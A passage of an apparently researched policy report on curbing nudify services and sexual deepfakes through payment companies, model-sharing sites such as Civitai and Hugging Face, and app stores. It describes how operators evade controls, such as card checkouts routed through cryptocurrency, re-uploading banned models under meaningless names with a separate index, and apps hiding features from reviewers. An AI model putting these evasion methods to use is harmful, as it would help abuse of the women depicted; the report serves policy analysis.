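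Ding and colleagues also cite the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, which found that phone apps capable of undressing women or putting them in minimal clothing had earned $117 million. Some of that money presumably came from people who used the apps for other purposes, so adding it to the websites' revenue would not give the size of the trade.

Card payments are less common on nudify sites than the card logos on them suggest. In ISD's survey of 181 sites, software detected references to Square on 39 and PayPal on 20, while Visa branding appeared on 19 and Mastercard branding on 14. But on the 28 sites it examined closely, ISD found that some card options run through cryptocurrency companies. The customer sees what looks like an ordinary card checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency.

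When a customer pays a nudify site by buying cryptocurrency with a card, the card network's records of a test purchase may lead to the company that supplied the cryptocurrency and not to the site. Lakatos found that some sites took card payments with the help of Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary. A card network would have little reason to drop a large cryptocurrency company over a few of the places its customers send money. It could instead require the company to stop serving nudify sites, much as it now requires acquirers to drop merchants. But the company would need to know which sites were receiving the money, which is harder when there is an extra intermediary.

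Some services take Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside Telegram. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, as did most of the nudify bots on Telegram. Customers don't have to give the bot their card details, which may make them feel safer. Taking Stars bypasses the usual checks on merchants, but it makes the services depend on Telegram, Apple and Google. Telegram can see which bot receives the Stars, so it is better placed to act than the customer's card issuer.

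The most elaborate payment system ISD describes belonged to a site with more than a million visitors a month. The site accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited people to collect money through their personal payment accounts and pass it on, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Payment companies can close those accounts too, and the site has to keep finding people willing to take the risk. A popular service can therefore get around the loss of normal card payments, though probably at considerable cost.

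Freelancers who make sexual deepfakes to order can accept card payments by selling on a marketplace that already takes cards. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, 87.6% of the Fiverr listings broke the site's rules on pornography and deepfakes. A card network probably sees only a payment to Fiverr, so it depends on Fiverr to find and remove the sellers.

No published study appears to measure how many sales a nudify service lost after its card payments stopped. The closest evidence is indirect. Sites still display card logos and pay for complicated ways to accept cards, which suggests that some customers wouldn't otherwise buy. Records from Lizard Stresser also suggest this, but they date from 2014 and 2015, when fewer people had used cryptocurrency and fewer services let customers buy it with a card during checkout.

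### Whether payments are the best chokepoint

Research on spam and booters provides good evidence that payment companies can disrupt illegal online businesses. However, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) concludes from a review of earlier work that cutting off revenue has had a limited deterrent effect because people find other sources of income. Its examples include websites that moved to less reputable advertising networks and the model-sharing site Civitai, which turned to cryptocurrency after it lost card payments.

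These findings conflict less than they may seem to. Websites funded by advertising can change advertising networks without their users having to do anything, but a seller that switches from cards to cryptocurrency needs each customer to switch too. The software campaign also involved relentless complaints against every seller, and few other cut-offs have been as thorough.

Nobody has run a comparable campaign against nudify services. The software manufacturer had a financial interest in stopping the sales, money to spend on test purchases and a recognised right to complain. The women whose photos people upload to nudify sites often don't know which site made the picture, and may not know it exists. An investigator could make test purchases on their behalf, and could trace the payment by buying credits without uploading anyone's photo. Payment companies could also search for nudify merchants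 themselves, as 47 state attorneys general urged them to do in 2025. Lawsuits such as the one against Visa over Pornhub may give them more reason to do so.

Free images are a bigger difficulty. Sellers of pills have to supply a physical product, but another image costs a nudify site very little, so it can give some away. Someone who wants a single picture may never need to pay, and even a blurred or watermarked sample can humiliate the person in it. Payment companies can act against these images only indirectly, by reducing the income that makes it worthwhile to run the site and give away samples.

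Hobbyists who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no customers and need no merchant account. Some also make pictures for others for free. ISD found 4chan users posting photos of women and describing how they wanted someone to alter the photos.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that out of every 1,000 fake nudes, customers pay for 500 by card, nudify sites give away 200 and hobbyists make 300. Payment companies then cut off all the sites, but 60% of the card sales continue through cryptocurrency or other methods. The cutoff prevents 200 images, or 20% of the total. If the lost income also makes half the sites close, and their free users don't go elsewhere, that prevents another 100. Even a completely effective payment cutoff would not affect the 300 images made by hobbyists.

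A web host that removes a nudify site stops both its free and its paid images, so it can prevent more of the harm than a payment company can, but the operator can often move to another host quickly. Cutting off payments is probably the better approach against established businesses that rely on many casual customers, especially if the card networks and the main cryptocurrency intermediaries act together. The case for this is much weaker with small services that can survive on cryptocurrency from a few committed customers.

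## Model-sharing sites

Payment companies can affect the supply of models to hobbyists who make fake nudes on their own computers, even though these hobbyists need no merchant account. Many of the model files they trade first appeared on model-sharing sites, and some of those sites depend on card payments.

### What the sites offer

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) defines a model-sharing site as one to which outsiders can upload models. Hugging Face hosts models for all kinds of work, including translation and speech recognition, and many researchers and companies rely on it. Civitai, which started in 2022, and its competitor Tensor.Art specialise in images.

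Someone with a suitable computer can fine-tune a model fairly easily. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found creators who said they had trained a model of a person on as few as 20 pictures. According to one video tutorial, the training would take 15 minutes on a machine with 24 GB of graphics memory. But many people don't own such a machine or don't want to learn the software. A model-sharing site gives them a model that someone else has trained, along with samples of its output.

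On Civitai, users can generate images on the site itself, without running the model file themselves, and pay in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost $5 for 5,000 units at the time of the study. In 2023 the site also introduced "bounties", which let users offer Buzz for the best model of a subject of their choice. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, many of the early bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

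Hugging Face has a similar feature called Spaces, which are small web apps that let visitors use a model through a browser.

### How many models depict real people

Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Four in five of these models were LoRAs. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since November 2022, and creators were adding almost 2,400 a month by December 2024. Despite the tag, one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

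The 100 most popular of these models accounted for about a tenth of the downloads. Ninety-seven depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Forty-six depicted people in television and film, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. Downloads are a poor guide to how many images people make, because one person may download hundreds of files and never use most of them, while another may make thousands of images with a single file.

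A fairly small group supplied the models. The researchers counted 2,804 uploaders, half of whom had shared only one celebrity model, but a single account had shared 975.

In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted models of real people using Civitai's own label for them, "person of interest". The label applied to 33,804 of the 221,304 add-on files on the site in January 2025, or about 15%. These files and the 34,439 celebrity models probably overlap almost entirely, so adding the two totals would count most of the models twice.

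Wagner and Cetinic identified the people by extracting names from the model titles and asking three language models for each person's country, gender and profession. They kept an answer only if at least two of the three agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. Removing duplicates left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. A language model can recognise only people with some public record, so this method misses the private individuals who may be least able to get a model removed.

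Hawkins and colleagues also compared Civitai with Hugging Face. They searched both sites for variants with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, excluded little-used ones, and judged from each model's name and description whether it depicted an identifiable person.

| Variants examined | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, depicting a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
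| Flux | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, depicting a real person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the Civitai sample included only LoRAs, the usual format for models of people. Even so, Civitai was clearly the main catalogue of such models at the end of 2024. Around 96% of the real people in the combined sample were women.

It is harder to say how many of these models people used for sexual images. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". They had reason to avoid the explicit tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. But it allowed models of real people, so a creator could share one that was good at making nudes as long as the sample pictures showed the person clothed.

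### Civitai and its payment processors

According to Civitai (2025), its payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. That would have meant removing most of what users posted. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of new images Civitai classed as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

Civitai first tried a partial concession to payment processors. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a company post about moderation, says the site added several content categories in April 2025 because payment processors needed them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes new bans on content depicting incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. Creators could still share models of real people but could no longer earn money from them, and the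 site made those models harder to find.

Civitai's card processor withdrew anyway. *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), which Civitai posted on 20 May, warned users that they had until Friday 23 May to buy Buzz or an annual membership by card. The processor stopped taking payments a day early, on 22 May.

Also on 22 May, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban covered innocent pictures as well as sexual ones, and included fan art of a film character if it resembled the actor. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue its talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law that President Trump had signed that week.

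Civitai banned these models after it had announced the loss of its card processor, while it was trying to attract a new one. The old processor seems to have objected mainly to pornography in general. LA Weekly attributes its departure to discomfort with AI-generated explicit content, which fits Civitai's account of the January ultimatum. Yet Civitai kept its pornography of fictional people and removed even clothed pictures of real ones. Most of the detail about the negotiations comes from Civitai, which had an interest in making the processors look unreasonable.

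Over the next few months, Civitai sold Buzz through gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying it fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Figures on how losing card payments affects an AI image site are rare, but that loss may not explain the whole drop. The site had just removed a popular category of models, and some users had stocked up on Buzz or bought a year's membership before the deadline. Civitai also blocked visitors from the United Kingdom in late July.

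Card payments returned in October 2025, but only on Civitai Green, a separate site that uses the processor Stripe and doesn't allow sexual content. The original site still allowed it. To get card payments back, Civitai also stopped letting users make sexual images anywhere with the free Buzz they earned by taking part in the community. Payment companies were therefore able to restrict free images too. Users could still spend free Buzz on training LoRAs.

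### Where the banned models went

Tensor.Art was an obvious alternative for people who had shared or used these models on Civitai, though there seems to be no count of how many moved there. In July 2025 Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and models of real celebrities, and it too blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

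Other users had started copying Civitai's catalogue before it banned models of real people. They began organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when the first policy changes made further removals seem likely, and worked faster once Civitai announced the ban. One of them shared a program that transferred models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models. The reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic.

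Roughly a tenth of the deleted models had appeared on this one site within a couple of months. The number of surviving copies is certainly higher, because people also kept files on their own computers. Civitai briefly left the models available to their uploaders, which may have helped the archivists. Immediate deletion would have left less time for copying, but lawful creators would have lost their work.

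On Hugging Face, the copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity. Users instead entered a model's old name or Civitai address on a separate website, which gave them a link to the copy. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the study of 4chan, found a similar dependence on a single public archive, which supplied 98.7% of the sexual models that people shared in the threads. Nearly all of those had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and the original site had removed 63% of them at least once. The study recommends that sites concentrate on preventing publication, because deletion comes too late.

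If the files in these archives have meaningless names, people need the index to find them, so a host that removed the index could make thousands of copies much less useful at once. The effect would probably be temporary, because an index is far smaller than the models and easier to copy.

Hugging Face was slow to act on the re-uploads. Transformer asked about them in July 2025, a week after the 404 Media report, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokesperson replied that the company was always working to identify prohibited content and asked for specific reports, but she did not say whether the company was looking for the models on its own.

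### What a site can learn from a file

Even a site that wants to remove abusive models has trouble identifying them. Gorwa and Veale explain that some models contain parts of their training data and reproduce them. GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its data. They add that a model can combine what it learned into something that appeared nowhere in that data, such as a new picture in a particular artist's style. The host usually can't see the training data, and even if it could, it might not foresee what the model would produce.

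A model's effects also depend on how people use it. Hugging Face faced this problem in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts scraped from a notorious 4chan board. He used it to run a bot that posted more than 30,000 messages there, then shared the model on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first proposed keeping the file available with stronger warnings and turning off the browser demo, which would have restricted casual users more than skilled ones. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that a model is a tool, and this one had a legitimate use because researchers could study it to improve the detection of abusive posts.

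Even an accurate description of an image-model file may not show whether it will be misused. The same LoRA of an actress can produce a portrait or a nude. Users can also make a nude of her by combining two add-ons, one trained only on her face and the other only on generic nude bodies. One of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai in January 2025 was called *Nudify XL: Better Bodies*, with 363,060 downloads.

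The simplest clues a site has are the name, tags and sample pictures, but the uploader supplies all of these and can make them misleading. Wagner and Cetinic also found that many files still contained the captions from their training, and about half of the files with readable captions included at least one sexual term. But software had often written those captions, and an uploader can delete them.

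Exact copies are much easier to find. Civitai identified each model by its hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents of the file. Identical files have the same hash, whatever their names. Hugging Face could have compared its files with a list of hashes from Civitai and found any unaltered copies without deciding what they were for. This method would miss a new model of the same person, or an old one that someone had changed even slightly.

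The best practical argument for Civitai's broad ban may be that moderators need to check only whether a model depicts a real person, which is easier than judging whether anyone intends to make nudes with it. But the ban can also remove models that have legitimate uses. Two of the models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and people could have used them for political satire.

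Checking uploads before publication can also help. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for producing photorealistic images of minors. They took this as evidence that a site can keep out prohibited models by actively enforcing its rules. However, they relied on names and descriptions and would have missed a well-disguised file, so the evidence is not conclusive.

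### Hugging Face and the regulators

In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service for all account holders after the regulator raised concerns about compliance (eSafety, 2025). Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risks of the models they upload, specifically to prevent people from using them to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, from a user's report or its own checks, it must enforce the terms. If it fails to, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

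The rule behind this is most likely the Australian Government (2024) industry standard for "designated internet services", which applies to services based anywhere in the world so far as people in Australia use them. The new terms don't cover fake nudes of adults. The company also has to enforce them only once it becomes aware of a breach, and it has little reason to check a file called "Test model".

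Eight months later, Hugging Face faced criticism over its Spaces. The European non-profit AI Forensics gave nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces a picture of a clothed woman and a six-word request for the same picture topless, and seven produced it. The researchers didn't need to disguise the request, though Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse similar ones, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

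The researchers also created Spaces of their own. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that 73% of the requests they monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Requests to sexualise a person therefore made up about 61% of all monitored requests. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited showed any sign of moderation. Bouchaud and Semenzin caution that a language model did part of the classification and that they did not examine private or restricted Spaces.

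People use a Space through Hugging Face's own website, so it is possible to check their requests and the resulting pictures. Hugging Face therefore can't excuse these results by saying that it can't see how a file is used. The creator of a Space could install a filter, and Hugging Face could require one for image editors. The company would then have a responsibility more like that of a developer running its own model.

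The findings led to political pressure within days. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). In the United States, the Joint Economic Committee of Congress (2026) questioned in a letter what Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children from exploitation.

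Payment companies probably have less influence over Hugging Face than over Civitai. In 2023 Hugging Face had investments from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and it was building a business around paid tools for running and training models. Nvidia has since bought the company. A business with corporate customers has less to lose from a dispute about consumer card payments, though it may care more about its reputation and regulators.

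The three sites' rules, as far as the evidence shows, are as follows:

| Site | Models of real people | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Banned since May 2025, whether sexual or not | Allowed on the main site, with some categories banned; not allowed on Civitai Green |
| Tensor.Art | Celebrity models "temporarily" restricted in July 2025; current position unclear | "Temporarily" restricted in July 2025; current position unclear |
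| Hugging Face | No clear general ban | Banned if people use it for harassment or make it without explicit consent |

Civitai was still using software to detect real people in November 2025, and later research gives no sign that it has lifted its ban on models of real people. In May 2025, it said it might bring back some of these models if it could verify consent.

Accounts differ on whether Hugging Face's policy prohibits models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and they think such models probably violate it. 404 Media found no explicit prohibition. The disagreement may be about whether a model "represents" someone in the way a picture does. Enforcement seems patchy in other areas too. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (November 2026) that the site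 had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained.

### Whether the ban reduced abuse

Civitai's ban closed the main public catalogue of models of real people and removed at least 50,000 files from it. Nobody has shown whether people then made fewer abusive images. Neither Civitai nor researchers could count the images that people made at home with models they had already downloaded.

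Civitai's ban on content depicting real people probably reduced the making of non-consensual AI pornography somewhat. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the change would significantly hamper it, at least for a time. A casual user who once searched Civitai for a celebrity's name had to know about an archive and probably had to run the model on a personal computer. The archives can't supply a model of someone whom nobody had modelled before. New models became harder to share, and people could no longer post a bounty for one on Civitai.

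The evidence of displacement is also incomplete. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 4chan users briefly shared more models and related resources in July and August 2025, and suggested that Civitai's ban might have driven them there. But the increase came two months after the ban and coincided more closely with Tensor.Art's restrictions and Civitai's withdrawal from the United Kingdom, either of which may have contributed.

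A May 2026 search of Civitai and Hugging Face, described in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), found over 29,000 models whose names included terms often associated with synthetic NCII or child abuse material. This count of remaining models doesn't settle the question either, because the terms included "realistic" and "girl" as well as "undress", and the researchers caution that a match is not a clear sign of a model's purpose.

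The ban may also matter less as image editors improve. A LoRA of a particular person was useful because a general-purpose model couldn't depict her reliably from a written description. The editors that AI Forensics tested needed only one photo and a short request. They can make a fake nude of a classmate or colleague as easily as one of a celebrity, and they don't require a model of that person, which a site could remove.

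## App stores

Photo editors that can turn a single picture of someone into a fake nude also come as phone apps, which most people get from Apple's App Store or the Google Play Store. Apple and Google prohibit these "nudify" apps and control more of an app's business than a payment processor or a model-sharing site does, but investigators kept finding them in both stores during 2026.

### What Apple and Google control

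To offer an iPhone app to the public, a developer opens an account with Apple and submits the app for review. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require the developer to describe the app's features, keep its servers running during the review and give reviewers a way past any login. If an app turns out to have hidden features, Apple can remove it and close the developer's account, which also takes down the developer's other apps. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, presumably for all kinds of violations. Google also reviews apps and can suspend them.

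The stores also influence which apps people find. They suggest searches as people type and mix paid listings with ordinary ones in the results. Apple sells and places all the advertising in its store.

Every app has an age rating, which parental controls use to limit what a child can install. Apple bases it on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Google attributes its ratings to an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, but these also depend on what developers say about their apps. A correct rating might keep children from installing a nudify app, but it doesn't protect the people whose photos adults use in it.

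Both companies also process in-app payments and keep up to 30% of the money. If they remove an app, its developer loses a payment system as well as a place in the store.

### Installing apps from outside the store

iPhone owners have few other ways to get an app. In the European Union, developers can also use other companies' stores or their own websites, and in Japan they can use other stores. Apple still checks these apps, in a process called notarisation, but applies fewer of its rules. As of April 2026, its ban on pornography covered only the App Store, while its ban on hidden features covered apps from elsewhere too. An openly pornographic app could therefore be acceptable outside the store when a disguised one was not.

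Android is more open. Owners can install an app from another store or from a file on a website, usually after changing a setting and dismissing a warning. Google announced in 2025 that it would require the developers of such apps to verify their identity, but it doesn't review what the apps do as part of this check.

A nudify operator removed from the Play Store can offer the same app on its website, but one removed from the App Store must, in most countries, send iPhone users to a web version. Having to use the web may not hurt the operator much, because a nudify service needs little from the phone except a photo. But removal from either store also cuts the operator off from the store's search results, advertising and payment system, which probably bring in many casual customers. How many users keep using an app after a store removes it is unknown.

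### Three investigations in 2026

The Tech Transparency Project investigated Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. The first report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, came out in January. The researchers searched for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictitious women. They asked apps that made images or videos from written instructions to undress the woman, and with face-swapping apps they tried to put her face on a nude body.

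The group counted 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could show a woman nude, partly nude or in something like a bikini. It later described this as more than 100 apps, but 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 and warned other developers that their apps could be removed too. Google removed 31.

Some developers changed their apps instead. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company, agreed that its dress-up app, which had more than 10 million downloads, shouldn't have produced a nude. It released an Android update with stronger checks.

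In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined how the stores' search and advertising systems handled these apps. Using new accounts, the researchers typed seven search terms and recorded the suggestions that appeared after each keystroke. They then tested the first ten results for each term, including ads. Eighteen of the 46 different apps in Apple's results could digitally undress a woman, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. Some of the suggested searches led to more of these apps.

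An ad for a nudify app was the top result in three of the Apple searches. The results of two Google searches included a row of sponsored apps, many of them blatantly pornographic. Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven after the group and Bloomberg shared the findings. Neither company explained why its search system had directed people to the apps.

The last of the three, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), came out on 19 October. The researchers created four accounts for a 13-year-old American boy, two with each company, one of which had parental controls on. They tested the first 15 results for each of 14 search terms. Both stores now blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", at least for these accounts, but terms such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor" still worked. The accounts could access 135 nudify apps in total.

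The parental controls limited the boy to apps rated 13 or below and required a parent to approve each download. Neither measure helps much when the rating is wrong, because a parent has little reason to refuse a photo editor that seems suitable for a 13-year-old.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers found apps | Searches such as "nudify", plus a list from CNBC | First 10 results for 7 terms | First 15 results for 14 terms |
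| Apps that could undress someone | Apple 47, Google 55 | Apple 18, Google 20 | 135 in total |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removals | Apple 28, Google 31 | Apple 15, Google 7 | Both removed some |

The stores still carried nudify apps after two rounds of removals. In each round, the companies acted on apps that someone else had found. The October figures don't show that the number of these apps grew, because the researchers searched for more terms and tested more results for each.

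### What the download and revenue totals count

The totals come from AppMagic, an app market analysis company. They cover each app's whole history and include everyone who downloaded it or paid for something in it, whatever they used it for. They are probably estimates, since Apple doesn't publish download counts.

Most of the 5.5 billion downloads in the October report can't have been for making fake nudes, since that would be enough for two out of every three people on Earth. Its 135 apps averaged about 41 million downloads each, compared with 11 million for the 64 apps in January, probably because the October searches included phrases such as "AI video generator", which bring up popular general-purpose editors.

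The revenue figures have the same problem. The October figure for apps is more than 100 times the estimate of about $36 million for 85 nudify websites, which sell little else. The April apps had earned slightly more than the January ones despite far fewer downloads, which shows how much these totals depend on the apps a search returns.

The totals still help measure how many people had a tool that could make fake nudes. If one download in a hundred led to a fake nude of a real person, that would be 55 million of the downloads in the October report. That proportion is hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies that run these apps can measure the real one.

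### Face-swap apps without filters

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested one kind of app more systematically in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, but many only placed a face into the developer's own templates, didn't swap faces or no longer worked. The remaining 155 accepted any two pictures. In each of these, the researchers tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images showing a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin.

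| Result | Apple (85 apps) | Google (70 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) |
| Allowed some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) |

None of the apps advertised this ability. The researchers found that an app's description, terms of service, privacy policy and popularity did not help identify the unsafe ones. A few apps warned users against explicit pictures but still produced them. 56% of the unsafe apps charged for face swaps, compared with 30% of the safe ones, but this pattern is too weak to identify an unsafe app without testing it.

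Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's apps did better because Google required generative AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple had no equivalent rule. That is plausible, but the Tech Transparency Project's April test, which covered a wider mix of apps, found almost no difference between the stores (39% of Apple's results and 41% of Google's). Even if Google's rule helped, most of the face-swap apps in its store still broke it.

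Testing an app properly also takes more than one picture. Sixteen of the 155 apps blocked some of the nude swaps and allowed others, and eight of these allowed them only for people with dark skin. Reface, the most popular app in the sample, produced a nude image only of the man with dark skin. Its lawyer had told the Tech Transparency Project that Google investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. Google may have tested too few different pictures, or the app may have changed after Google's review.

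### What removal does

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it. In October, the Tech Transparency Project found that nudify apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores. If an app has already reached millions of people, removing it may do little to stop them from using it.

But most of these apps probably need a server to make an image. Of the 98 face-swap apps whose privacy policies mentioned facial data, 81 processed it in the cloud and 17 on the phone, according to Daffalla and colleagues. A company that supplies the server could disable every installed copy of such an app at once, which an app store can't do by removing a listing. Apple and Google might be able to disable the copies through the phones' operating systems, but Zittrain warned against this kind of power.

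A developer with a lawful business may respond to a threat of removal by fixing the app, which also protects people from its existing users. DreamFace and RemakeFace produced nudes in January. When the Tech Transparency Project tested them again in April, the most revealing images they produced showed people in bikinis. This was an improvement, though it still appeared to break Google's rules.

Apple also threatened to remove xAI's chatbot from the App Store during the Grok scandal, and approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). Regulators in several countries were investigating Grok at the same time, so it is uncertain how much Apple's threat contributed to the safeguards.

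By April, Grok's own apps refused to undress women in uploaded photos. But *Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat*, another developer's app that used Grok to generate images, produced a topless picture on request. Its developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this, and he tightened the settings. The model's supplier could have prevented the problem for every app that used its service.

### Apple's revised guidelines

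Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the forthcoming report. Apple had already faced months of bad publicity over the project's earlier findings, and San Francisco officials had demanded that it remove several apps.

According to Apple's announcement, guideline 1.2 now explicitly requires apps to prevent and remove non-consensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI. A new guideline, 2.5.19, deals with "bait-and-switch" apps, which hide a harmful feature during review and reveal it after approval. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, notes that developers who do this can lose both the app and their membership of Apple's developer programme.

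Much of this was already in the rules. Apple acknowledged that it had long prohibited both pornography and hidden features, and the April edition of the guidelines set out the same penalties for deceiving reviewers. The addition of AI content creation apps to those that guideline 1.2 lists as needing safeguards may be more important. It begins to fill the gap that Daffalla and colleagues found in Apple's policy, because it covers general-purpose editors that nobody designed for making nudes.

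Rijo points out that Apple's summary of the guideline doesn't exactly match the guideline itself. The summary describes a duty to prevent the images, but the guideline requires a way to filter objectionable material before users post it. That makes sense for a social network, but a face-swap app may only let users save pictures to their phones, so its developer could argue that the filtering requirement doesn't apply.

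### More than 400 linked apps and domains

Just over two weeks after Apple published its new rules, WIRED and AI Forensics exposed a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. The apps claimed to offer everyday services such as language lessons or pet portraits, but let some users make explicit images and videos from photos of real people. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited.

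According to the WIRED excerpts in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026), the network had apparently been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week. Some customers came through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and they could pay with Apple Pay or Google Pay. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation. The figure of 400 includes websites as well as apps, so it does not show that Apple left hundreds of the apps in its store.

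The earlier counts by the Tech Transparency Project and by Daffalla and colleagues probably leave out many of these apps. A search for "face swap" won't usually turn up a language tutor, and someone who installs one may never see the hidden feature.

Tsai, a Mac developer who writes about Apple's policies, doubts that new rules will help. He argues that app review can't prevent a bait-and-switch, only punish the developer afterwards. A reviewer sees how an app behaves during the review, but the developer can later change what the app offers without the reviewer's knowledge.

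### Why the stores miss these apps

Apple and Google had a good excuse for missing the apps in the November network, whose features were hidden, but not for missing most of the others. In January and April, the researchers found nudify apps by typing "nudify" into the search box and trying the free features, which Apple and Google could also have done. Both companies could have blocked the most obvious search terms much earlier than they did, and Apple could have tested the apps it sold ads for.

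The general-purpose editors take more work to detect, because only a test reveals whether they have a filter, but testing is not especially difficult. If each of the 420 apps in the face-swap study took half an hour to check, one person could finish them all in five to six weeks. The stores would have to repeat the tests as apps changed and cover other kinds of editor, but both companies can afford that. Daffalla and colleagues recommend regular tests on a sample of apps. They also want American lawmakers to protect testers who use AI-generated nudes, since legal uncertainty may discourage this work.

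Weak incentives probably explain most of these failures. Testing costs money and delays lawful developers, while the people it protects are mostly not the app's customers. Critics often blame the commission, which is probably not the main problem. Even at 30%, the commission on the $3.9 billion in the October report would be about $1.2 billion, spread over several years and two companies, and Apple alone takes in more than $400 billion a year. Most of that commission presumably came from lawful uses that would continue if the apps had filters.

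The timing of the companies' actions supports this view. Removals followed each report, and Apple's new rules came days after a request for comment.

The limits of review matter more for disguised apps, which may become more common if stores get better at catching obvious ones. Reviewers can't rely on what a developer shows them, so stores would have to test apps after approval, under the same conditions as ordinary customers. They could also look for connections between developer accounts, such as shared servers or payment details. A network that publishes dozens of apps in a week should be easier to notice than any single app in it.

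Punishing developers on weaker evidence would be riskier. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's app review, says Apple closed the account of an AI photo app's developer for alleged dishonesty. In posts that Tsai quotes, Shoemaker writes that Apple's notice didn't identify the app, the date or the behaviour at issue. He also objects that review staff now close such accounts themselves, whereas in his time a separate fraud team had to find evidence of real fraud.

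## Web hosts, content delivery networks and domain names

The companies that keep a nudify service's server running and reachable can cut off everyone who uses it, whether through a website or an installed app. But the operator can replace most of these companies within hours or days.

### What each company supplies

| Supplier | What its withdrawal breaks | Time to replace it | What it can see |
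|---|---|---|---|
| Web host | The whole site | Hours to days | The public pages, and stored files if it inspects them |
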